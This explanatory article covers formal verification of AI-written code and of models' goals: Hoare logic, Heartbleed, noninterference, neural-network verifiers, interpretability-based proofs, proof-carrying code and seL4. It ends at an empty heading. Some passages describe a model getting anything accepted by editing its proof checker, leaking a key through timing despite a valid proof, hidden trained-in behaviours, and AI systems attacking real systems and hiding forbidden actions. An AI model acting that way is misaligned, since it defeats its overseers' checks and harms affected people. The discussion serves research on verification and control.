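# Provably correct AI code: whether a model's goals and the security-critical software it writes can be formally verified

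## What a formal proof about a program says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. The idea is nearly as old as the programmable computer. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, identifies three founding articles, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Formal verification took so much work that it remained a specialty for decades. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years, which Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates as half a person-day per line of code.

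Language models have made it feasible to verify much more software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026).

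The phrase "provably correct AI" can refer to the claim that a model's training gave it the right goals, or to the claim that a program the model wrote meets a given specification. Establishing the second claim requires no knowledge of the model, because the proof is a text that a separate program checks step by step. Even a model with terrible goals can write a valid proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of a verified compiler, makes this a design rule, under which the user trusts the specification and the proof checker but places no trust in the model. Verifying a model's programs, however many, also does not prove that its goals are good.

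### Preconditions, postconditions and loops

The basic statement about a program is the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}. The precondition P describes the state before the program C runs, and the postcondition Q describes the state afterwards. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) gave a handful of rules for deriving such triples from the text of a program.

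The rule for assignment works backwards. Suppose x > 0 has to hold after the command x := y − 3. Then y − 3 > 0 has to hold before it, so the precondition is y > 3. Commands can be chained when the postcondition of each implies the precondition of the next. Loops are harder because the number of passes may not be known in advance. The prover looks for a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. The invariant is then still true when the loop ends, however many times it ran.

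Hoare's example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, producing a quotient q and a remainder r. All the numbers are non-negative integers.

```
r := x;  q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

The invariant is x = r + y·q. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, and (r − y) + y·(q + 1) equals r + y·q, so the invariant still holds. The loop stops only when its test fails, which means r < y. At that point x = r + y·q and r < y, which is what dividing with a remainder means. The proof doesn't depend on particular values of x and y.

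If y is 0, however, the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever. The triple is still true because, as Hoare pointed out, it concerns only runs that finish. Termination has to be proved separately, usually by finding a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink forever. Here that quantity is r, provided y > 0.

### The echo routine

The same reasoning catches security flaws. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, has a "heartbeat" feature by which one computer checks that another is still there. The standard comes from Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2012), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension*. One side sends a message, and the other must send back an exact copy of its payload. The message also has a field in which the sender states how long the payload is. Let p be the payload that actually arrived, |p|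 its true length in bytes, and n the length the sender stated. A server could echo n bytes of p like this:

```
i := 0
while i < n do
    out[i] := p[i];  i := i + 1
```

The postcondition is that out[j] = p[j] for every j from 0 to n − 1. The invariant is the same statement for the bytes copied so far, together with 0 ≤ i ≤ n. That leaves the read of p[i]. The bytes of p have the numbers 0 to |p| − 1, so the read is legitimate only when i < |p|, whereas all the prover knows inside the loop is that i < n. The loop reaches every value of i up to n − 1, and the largest is the one that matters: n − 1 < |p|, which for whole numbers is the same as n ≤ |p|. So the triple that one can prove is

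{n ≤ |p|} copy {out[j] = p[j] for all 0 ≤ j < n}

assuming that the reply buffer has room for n bytes.

Nothing yet guarantees the copy's precondition, n ≤ |p|, because an untrusted sender supplies n. The routine must therefore check n and drop the message if n > |p|. It then copies only when the precondition holds, so the routine as a whole needs no precondition on n and is safe whatever length the sender states.

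OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS, lacked the test. On 7 April 2014 OpenSSL (2014) announced that this flaw, known as Heartbleed, could reveal up to 64k of memory to a connected client or server. An attacker sends a payload of one byte and states n = 65,535, the largest number that fits in the two-byte length field. The routine copies the one byte and whatever follows it in memory, up to the stated length, and sends everything back. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards agency NIST, traces the failure from the missing check to a wrong size in the copying command, then to a pointer beyond the end of its buffer, and then to the exposure of sensitive information.

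The fix is the derived condition, adjusted to count the other fields of the message. Three bytes hold the message type and the stated length n, and the standard calls for at least 16 bytes of padding after the payload, so a message of total length L must satisfy 1 + 2 + n + 16 ≤ L. *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014) added exactly this test to the code. The patch first checks that the message is at least 19 bytes long, because reading the length field is also a read from memory. An attempt to prove the original code correct would have failed at both places where the patch added a test. The standard already told programmers to discard a message whose stated length is too large, so it was not at fault.

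### Proof against testing

With honest clients, n always equals |p|, so the unchecked routine passes every test. Fuzzing goes further by running a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. A fuzzer would probably try an input with n > |p| fairly soon. But reading past the end of p may not cause a crash, since the neighbouring memory often belongs to the same program, so fuzzing teams add tools that detect bad reads as they happen. Even with these tools, fuzzing tests only a sample of the possible inputs, and a 100-byte payload alone can take more than 10^240 values. The proof treats n and p as symbols, so it covers all their values at once.

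Memory errors show how much this matters in practice. In *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), twenty-one specialists attribute about two-thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major system to these errors, a rate that has hardly changed in two decades of code audits and fuzzing. Fuzzing may still have helped, since nobody knows what the rate would have been without it. The 2026 proofs allow a more direct comparison, because all 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project, and Anthropic still found bugs in them that had gone undetected for years. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that there were hundreds of these bugs and that the guarantee covers any input of up to 64 MB, which leaves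 larger files outside it.

Tests have one advantage over proofs about source code, which assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly. A test exercises both because it runs the compiled program on a real machine.

### Who finds the proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or a language model writes the proof, and a small part of the software, the kernel, checks every step. This approach dates to Automath in 1967. Because the kernel rejects invalid steps, nonsense from a model does little harm. Kleppmann considers this a main reason proofs suit language models so well.

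With verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the code. The verifier turns them into logical formulas, and an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides many formulas about numbers, arrays and bits, tries to prove or refute each one. For the echo routine, one of the formulas is "if 0 ≤ i, i < n and n ≤ |p|, then i < |p|". A solver proves this immediately. Without n ≤ |p|, it can return a counterexample such as |p| = 1, n = 2, i = 1, which is an out-of-bounds read like the one in Heartbleed.

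The drawbacks of the automation are that a solver sometimes fails to settle a harder formula and that the user has to trust a larger piece of software. A proof assistant can handle mathematics of any depth, but somebody must supply the argument. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025) describes a 2025 benchmark that showed the difference. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the task sets differed and the rates are now old.

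### What the proof can be about

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. This rules out reading past the end of a buffer, as in Heartbleed, and using a block of memory after the program has freed it. In *The Meaning of Memory Safety*, Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce (2017) object to defining memory safety by a list of forbidden errors, partly because programmers disagree about what counts as an error. They define it by what it lets one conclude about a piece of code, which is that the code can neither affect nor be affected by memory it cannot reach. The unchecked echo routine fails this definition too, because its reply depends on bytes outside the message.

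A routine that discards every heartbeat is memory-safe but not functionally correct, because functional correctness requires a program's results to be exactly those its specification describes. For the echo routine, that means replying with the first n bytes of p if n ≤ |p|, and otherwise not replying.

Noninterference, which dates to 1982 work by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, is the property that secret inputs cannot influence what an observer sees. Detecting a violation requires comparing two runs. Suppose the observer sends the payload "A" with n = 3 and gets back "A7f". That run alone doesn't show whether "7f" is part of a secret key or constant filler. Suppose the server then runs again with a different key and the same message. If the reply is now "Ac2" and nothing else has changed, the key has leaked into the reply.

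No rule that passes or fails runs one at a time can replace the comparison. Take programs with one secret bit and one output bit:

- The program that always outputs 0 leaks nothing, so the rule must pass both its runs: secret 0 with output 0, and secret 1 with output 0.
- The program that always outputs 1 leaks nothing either, so the rule must pass secret 0 with output 1, and secret 1 with output 1.
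- That is every run there is. The program that prints its secret therefore passes as well.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave the name hyperproperty to conditions like this one, which hold of a program's whole set of runs. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes a common version, observational determinism, as a formula about two runs π and π′ with public input l and output o:

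∀π ∀π′: (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

G stands for "at every moment". Whenever two runs have the same public input, their outputs agree throughout.

Hoare's method can still prove a property of this kind if the program C is followed by a copy C′, in which every variable has a new name, and the pair is treated as one program. The property to prove is then {l = l′} C; C′ {l = l′}, where l now stands for all the public variables and l′ for their copies. This means that if the public variables agree at the start, they agree at the end, whatever the secrets were. The specification also has to state what the observer can see. If that is only the bytes of the reply, a program whose running time depends on the key will pass.

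### From intention to effect

A guarantee about software in use has to survive a chain of steps, and a proof covers only some of them.

| Step | In the echo example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The server answers heartbeats and gives nothing else away | People have not thought through what they want |
| Specification | Reply with the first n bytes of p if n ≤ \|p\|, otherwise nothing | The formula omits something that matters, such as timing |
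| Code and proof | The loop, the length test, the invariant | The proof is about a simplified model of the code |
| Checker | A kernel or an SMT solver accepts the proof | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Compiled program | Machine instructions for the loop | The compiler changes the behaviour |
| Machine | A processor executes the instructions | The hardware departs from the mathematical model of it |
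| Physical effect | Bytes leave on a wire; in other software, a valve opens | The world departs from the model of it |

Hoare wrote in 1969 that once people have proved the program, its compiler and the hardware correct, only the reliability of the electronics limits confidence in the results. But some properties of a specification can be lost in a correct implementation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, with the choice left open. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit still meets this specification, even though it reveals the secret.

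Every proof along the chain has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this property holds". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company in *The proof is in the spec*, say that no checker can determine whether the formal model matches the implementation or whether the specification is what anyone wanted. They also give an example of a faulty assumption. Researchers gave a translation tool the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The tool's formal version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

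Even an assumption that can be satisfied leaves a program unprotected when an input violates it. The vulnerable copying loop satisfies its triple with the precondition n ≤ |p|, and a proof assistant would correctly accept the proof. But the proof would not have protected a server that received a one-byte payload with n = 65,535, because that input violates the precondition.

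## Whether a model's goals can be verified, and why pipelines check its outputs instead

To verify a model's goals the way they would verify a program, researchers would need a formal definition of what it means for a neural network to have a goal, a specification of which goals are acceptable, and a proof that the model's goals meet that specification. The proof would have to start from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. So far, researchers have competing definitions, no specification of acceptable goals for a general-purpose model, and proofs about weights only for fairly small networks and for properties much simpler than a goal.

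It is hard to define what it means for a system to have a goal. If it means only that the system's actions are the ones that best achieve that goal, then every system has one, if only the goal of doing exactly what it does. A record of past behaviour can also fit more than one goal. If an agent walks to the exit of every maze its testers build, and the exits are all green, its goal could be to reach the exit or to reach something green. Both goals predict the same steps until somebody builds a maze with a red exit. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises a formal definition by MacDermott and colleagues and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a high goal-directedness score shows only that a formal model fits the system well.

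Goal-directedness is easier to measure when the experimenters choose the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared an agent's moves on grids with the best moves towards a known goal. The agent was less accurate on larger grids, on grids with more obstacles and at greater distances from the goal. Presumably it navigates worse on harder grids, but the results would also fit an agent that pursues the goal less strongly when it is farther away. A definition suitable for proofs would have to distinguish poor navigation from weaker pursuit of the goal.

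One way around this is to replace the goal with a condition on outputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes a judge function J(i, o) that returns true when output o is acceptable for input i, and defines a model as aligned if J returns true for its output on every input. This definition no longer concerns goals, since two models with quite different goals count as equally aligned if they give the same outputs, but it does state a condition that a prover can at least try to prove.

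### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved the best-known negative result here in 1953. His theorem covers any property of the function a program computes, as opposed to a property of the program's text, that some computable functions have and others lack. No single procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program has such a property. Melo and colleagues' condition on outputs is a property of this kind.

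The proof shows that such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this in every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard version of the argument. Suppose a procedure D decides property P. Assume that a program that never returns anything lacks P (if it has P, the argument runs with the roles reversed), and pick a program q that has P. Now take any program M and any input w, and write a new program M′ that does the following with its own input y:

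1. Run M on w.
2. If that ever finishes, return q(y).

If M finishes on w, M′ computes the same function as q, so it has P. If M runs forever, M′ never returns anything, so it lacks P. Running D on M′ would therefore reveal whether M finishes on w, so D cannot exist.

This rules out any single procedure that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, such as Hoare's division program and the echo routine. Melo and colleagues also stress that engineers can build infinitely many systems that provably have a property by combining operations from a finite set, if each operation provably has the property and preserves it when combined.

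In principle, any question about an ordinary neural network's outputs can be settled by trying every input, because the network performs a fixed number of steps on an input of fixed size and so always halts. But a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with one byte for each of its 3,072 values, has 2^24,576 possible inputs. Proofs about such networks are hard because of the computation they require, and Rice's theorem has little to do with it.

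### Systems designed to be provable

Melo and colleagues argue that designers should build AI systems that always halt, because their properties then become decidable. For this to hold in general, the number of possible inputs must also be finite. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps, and return 1 if M has finished and 0 if it hasn't. This program halts on every n, but deciding whether it ever returns 1 requires deciding whether M halts, which is the halting problem.

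For a model that does halt, they describe a simple filter. The system passes each output to J, and if J rejects it, the system returns a fixed output that J is known to accept. The system therefore satisfies J on every input, whatever goals the model has. They acknowledge that J itself is difficult to write.

Agents, which are models running in a loop where each output affects the next input, are harder to verify. J evaluates single outputs, but a series of acceptable outputs can be unacceptable together, for instance when each of several harmless-looking messages carries one piece of a password. The loop may also never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This ensures that the agent halts, but J would still have to evaluate whole runs.

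A more radical approach is to skip training. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a small network directly, as numbers in its output. The network takes the state of an environment and picks the action with the highest score. If that action isn't available, the checking tool substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order, so the system always has a defined move. A model checker, a program that systematically explores the states of a mathematical model, can then test the network's behaviour against a specification. The method suits networks and environments small enough to explore, so it can't be used on anything like the language model that wrote the weights.

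### Bounding what a network can output

Most proofs about trained networks come from neural-network verification. Its theorems resemble Hoare triples, with a set of inputs as the precondition, the network as the program, and a condition on the outputs as the postcondition. A typical example is local robustness: if no pixel of this picture changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range, the network still gives it the same label.

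Many of these networks are built from linear operations and a function called ReLU, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the case at each ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can answer the question. Exact search works through the combinations of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations, so the search needs bounds to rule out most of them in bulk.

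The crudest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity could take. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds it by [−1, 1]. This is because the method uses the range of each ReLU, [0, 1], but not the fact that the two are equal. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to rule anything out.

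The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds values in the network with linear functions of the input instead of constants. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. So even if the verifier treats the two ReLUs as unrelated, their difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 this can reach 1, no better than before. With α = 1/2 the x terms cancel and the bound drops to 1/2. By symmetry the lower bound becomes −1/2. The α in the method's name refers to tuning these slopes.

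The verifier closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x ≥ 0, both ReLUs return x, and if x ≤ 0, both return 0, so the difference is always exactly 0. The β part includes these case splits when calculating the bounds. This combination of splitting and bounding, called branch and bound, avoids most of the exact search because it splits only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

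Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far such tools have come. α,β-CROWN won. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks and properties varied widely:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class |
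| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets a condition for a whole range of aircraft states |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 |

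The 94% success rate covers problems that participants voted into the main track, so it doesn't measure the share of networks that people can verify. Only 18 of those problems involve VGGNet-16. The vision transformers, which are the models in the table most similar to language models, have two or three layers, label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly, and use a substitute for one standard component. The largest language models have trillions of parameters.

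Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. One of the competition's networks for recognising small pictures identifies 84% of them correctly, and α,β-CROWN can guarantee the answer for 66% against changes of 2/255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%.

Verifying a network is NP-hard, so no method will be fast on every network unless P = NP. One set of competition problems shows why by encoding formulas from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short conditions, as networks with a single hidden layer. A verifier that handled all such networks quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. But NP-hardness doesn't imply that running time must grow exponentially, and it concerns the worst case, which may be very different from the networks people train.

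The sentence classifiers come closest to what one might want from a chatbot, since one of them detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. But the proof covers only a network with 128 hidden units, which classifies points that a separate, unverified language model produces from sentences. A paraphrase whose point falls outside the verified box has no guarantee.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't require tools to provide a checkable proof when they report that a property holds. Its organisers list machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. The organisers recorded one wrong result from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from an unfinished tool in last place. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers wrote with Claude Code over two months, settled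 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, but its users still have to take 1,947 proofs on trust. Many of the tools' algorithms also assume exact real-number arithmetic, although the networks run with rounding.

### Compact proofs

The tools above don't use any knowledge of how a network arrives at its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge could shorten a proof. Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

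The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention layer, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. For each model, they set out to prove that its accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some bound b. Each proof combined a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy with a record of that calculation for that model. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

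The models turned out to work in a simple way. They pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, and then copy whatever they attended to. The researchers built 102 proof strategies that used more or less of this explanation. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.92% |
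| Check the model's three internal pathways separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

Splitting the model into pathways made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowered the guarantee much more, to only 0.0003% in some variants, because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Each omitted part is small, but unless one knows how these parts combine, one must assume that they all contribute to a wrong answer.

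A 95.3% guarantee also leaves nearly 800,000 of the possible inputs uncovered. That hardly matters for a toy model that compares numbers, but it would matter a great deal for goals, because the usual worry is a model that behaves well except in rare situations, and a bound on average performance doesn't rule that out.

Gross and colleagues had to work out their proofs by hand for one kind of model and one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes later work on networks trained on group operations, from abstract algebra, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with no increase in length. The paper itself contributes a recipe for generating proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's activity at many layers with a single list of features. The error after each layer is at most K times the error before it, plus any error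 the layer adds, where K measures how much the layer can magnify differences. As a hypothetical example, if K were 2 and each of 12 layers added 0.01, the final bound would be about 41. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within a single layer but vacuous for the model as a whole.

### Extracting the algorithm

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose letting a neural network discover an algorithm, extracting the algorithm as ordinary code, and verifying that code instead of the network. They argue that neural networks are valuable because they learn well, and that the finished product doesn't have to be one. They expect that powerful deployed systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial.

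*Opening the AI black box* (2024) introduced MIPS, a fully automatic method that turns simple learned algorithms into Python, and called it a modest first step. MIPS works on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a transformer built for the purpose. Its attention can only fetch a value from somewhere in the input, and each of its arithmetic units normally takes just two numbers. After training, statistical tests identify what each attention head fetches, for example the value one position back. A search program then finds a formula for each arithmetic unit, such as 2a + b. The method performs comparably to MIPS on discrete tasks and also handles continuous values. The formulas are fitted to samples of the network's behaviour, so nobody has proved that the program and the network agree. This matters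 less because the program is meant to replace the network.

The main difficulty with the plan seems to be the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro note that learned systems translate better than any program people know how to write. If someone extracted one as a million lines of Python, a proof could establish that the code never crashes, but not that it translates well, because no one has a formal statement of what a good translation is. And if the network had learned a bad goal, a faithful extraction would copy that goal into the code. People might find it more easily there, which would help but would not prove that the code's goals are good.

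### What interpretability changed in 2026

Extraction and compact proofs both depend on understanding the network, and several results in late 2026 made this look more achievable. Researchers had long thought that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 2 to 4% remain unexplained. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested short written descriptions of neurons in another model. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish a passage that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at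 once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, roughly a word, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation of a single prediction therefore gets longer as models grow.

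The more basic problem for proofs is that these findings are statistical. A proof would have to assume the worst about the unexplained neurons and about every gap between a neuron's description and its behavior. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how large such gaps can be. They studied simplified stand-ins that researchers train to make a language model's layers readable. On one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they could prove that only two or three of the stand-in's 20 most active features stay among the most active when synonyms replace words. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changes after 21% of single-synonym swaps. They also had to treat each layer separately, because verifiers don't yet scale to a whole language model.

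Evidence about models' goals has improved. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into models. Such an audit can expose a bad goal, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the model has no bad goals. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on understanding network mechanisms completely. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it now prioritises work that can help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words.

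### Proof-carrying code

Pipelines for verified code avoid all these problems by asking for a proof about the program and none about the model. The idea is older than language models. Tegmark and Omohundro trace proof-carrying code to George Necula's 1998 thesis. It lets a user run a program from a stranger, as follows:

1. The user publishes a specification that any program must meet.
2. The producer sends a program together with a proof that it meets the specification.
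3. The user's own software works out, from the program it received, the formula that has to be true, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes that formula.
4. The program runs only if the check succeeds.

If the producer sends the echo routine from Heartbleed without the length test, the formula is false, so no valid proof of it exists, however clever or dishonest the producer is. Tampering with the program after writing the proof can't get a program that violates the specification accepted either, because the user's software recomputes the formula from the program it receives. Either the proof no longer proves the formula, or the altered program also meets the specification.

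This is in effect Melo and colleagues' filter with a proof checker as the judge. It works better for programs than for most outputs, because a program can be checked once for all its future inputs. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, since the checker only has to decide whether a given text is a valid proof, not whether an arbitrary program is safe. The checker will reject some safe programs because they come without a proof, so the difficulty created by undecidability falls on the producer, which has to find the proof.

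Finding a proof also takes much more work than checking one. The search can cover an enormous space, while one proof checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention, for a system called Metamath, is 300 lines of Python. They would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker, and would keep humans in control of the specification. Both restrictions are essential because a model that could edit the checker or the specification could get anything accepted.

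They go further and call proof the only path to controllable superhuman AI. Part of their argument is that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is true, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find or check. Exhaustively checking a toy model that compares four numbers took Gross and colleagues about 2^47 operations.

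The argument for proof-carrying code holds up well for the properties in the specification. If the checker and the rest of the trusted computing base are sound, the author's competence and motives do not affect whether the code has those properties. The argument is weaker for behavior the specification leaves open. If the echo routine's specification covers only the bytes of each reply, an author who wanted to leak the server's secret key could send one bit of it with each reply, by either delaying the reply a millisecond or not. The author could still supply a valid proof. A careless author would be very unlikely to write such code, so the model's goals still matter wherever the specification has a gap.

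The proof also covers only the finished program. A coding agent may work for hours before it delivers one, running commands on a real machine, often with passwords and a network connection. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. An agent could do either during a session and still deliver a valid proof, so its operators also need to restrict its access and monitor what it does. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend proofs to actions, so that a DNA synthesiser, for example, would refuse any job without a proof of safety. Such a proof would need a mathematical model of what the DNA does once it is made, the kind of world model that guaranteed safe AI relies on.

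## Verified systems and program synthesis before language models

Before language models could write proofs, people produced verified programs either by writing a program and proving by hand that it met its specification, or by using software that derived the program from the specification. Proving by hand produced the larger systems, the best known of which is seL4.

### seL4

An operating-system kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can corrupt anything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the functions that need this access, such as keeping programs out of each other's memory and passing messages between them. Device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs.

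Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved its functional correctness in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their method was refinement. A detailed description of a system refines a more abstract one if everything the detailed version can do is something the abstract version allows. They used three descriptions, which differ, for example, in how they choose the next thread, or task, to run:

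| Description | Which thread runs next |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any thread that is ready, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | The first ready thread, searching from the highest priority down |
| C code | The same search, carried out with pointers and arrays |

To prove that one description refines another, the prover defines a relation R that matches detailed states to abstract ones. For instance, R might match a linked list in memory to a set of threads. The prover then shows the following for every abstract state σ and detailed state s:

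If R(σ, s) holds and the detailed system can go from s to s′, then the abstract system can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the two systems start in matching states, they stay matched after every step. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Any Hoare triple proved about the abstract specification therefore holds for the C code. The proof also rules out crashes and infinite loops in system calls, even when a malicious program makes the calls.

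Most of the work went into invariants. For example, if seL4 keeps threads in a doubly linked list and the proof relies on every backward link being correct, the prover has to show that no other operation damages those links, including operations unrelated to threads. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another. In the first refinement step, invariants took 80% of the effort, and matching the two descriptions took the rest.

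Ordinary use and early work on a version for other processors had uncovered 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the executable specification, but some could crash the system or create a security hole. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, since nobody seems to have tested the code as thoroughly as they verified it. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, although other parts of the system have had bugs.

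The first proof left out the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of C that start the system. It also assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct, and it didn't show that the abstract specification was secure. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the later proofs that filled some of these gaps, and give the cost of each:

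| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing seL4 | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse | 9 |
| Abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Executable specification to C | 3 |
| Integrity: programs cannot change data without permission | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality: programs cannot learn data without permission | 3.4 |
| The compiled code matches the C code | 2 |

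Integrity was relatively easy to prove because Hoare triples can express it. The team proved it for the abstract specification, and refinement extended the result to the C code. Confidentiality is a form of noninterference, which refinement can destroy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, which can be refined into one that always outputs the secret bit. seL4's abstract scheduler had the same weakness because it could pick any ready thread, so an implementation that chose threads based on a secret would still have been a valid refinement. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing such open choices from the abstract specification and repairing the older proofs, compared with 20.4 person-months on the confidentiality proofs themselves.

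The team checked the compiled code with a tool that compares it with the C code and passes the resulting formulas to SMT solvers. This removed the compiler from the trusted computing base.

Each of these proofs applies to particular processors. In 2026 the company Proofcraft proved confidentiality for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Functional correctness and integrity were already proved, so this completed the security proofs for that architecture. In a talk for Proofcraft, Barry (2026) explained that the older arguments weren't enough because the AArch64 version supports virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents seL4 loads into physical registers. Those contents can still be there when seL4 switches to another program, so the proof has to show that the next program can't read them.

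Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proofs have grown from 200,000 lines to well over a million. They still cover only single-core configurations, and they don't rule out leaks through timing.

### CompCert and HACL*

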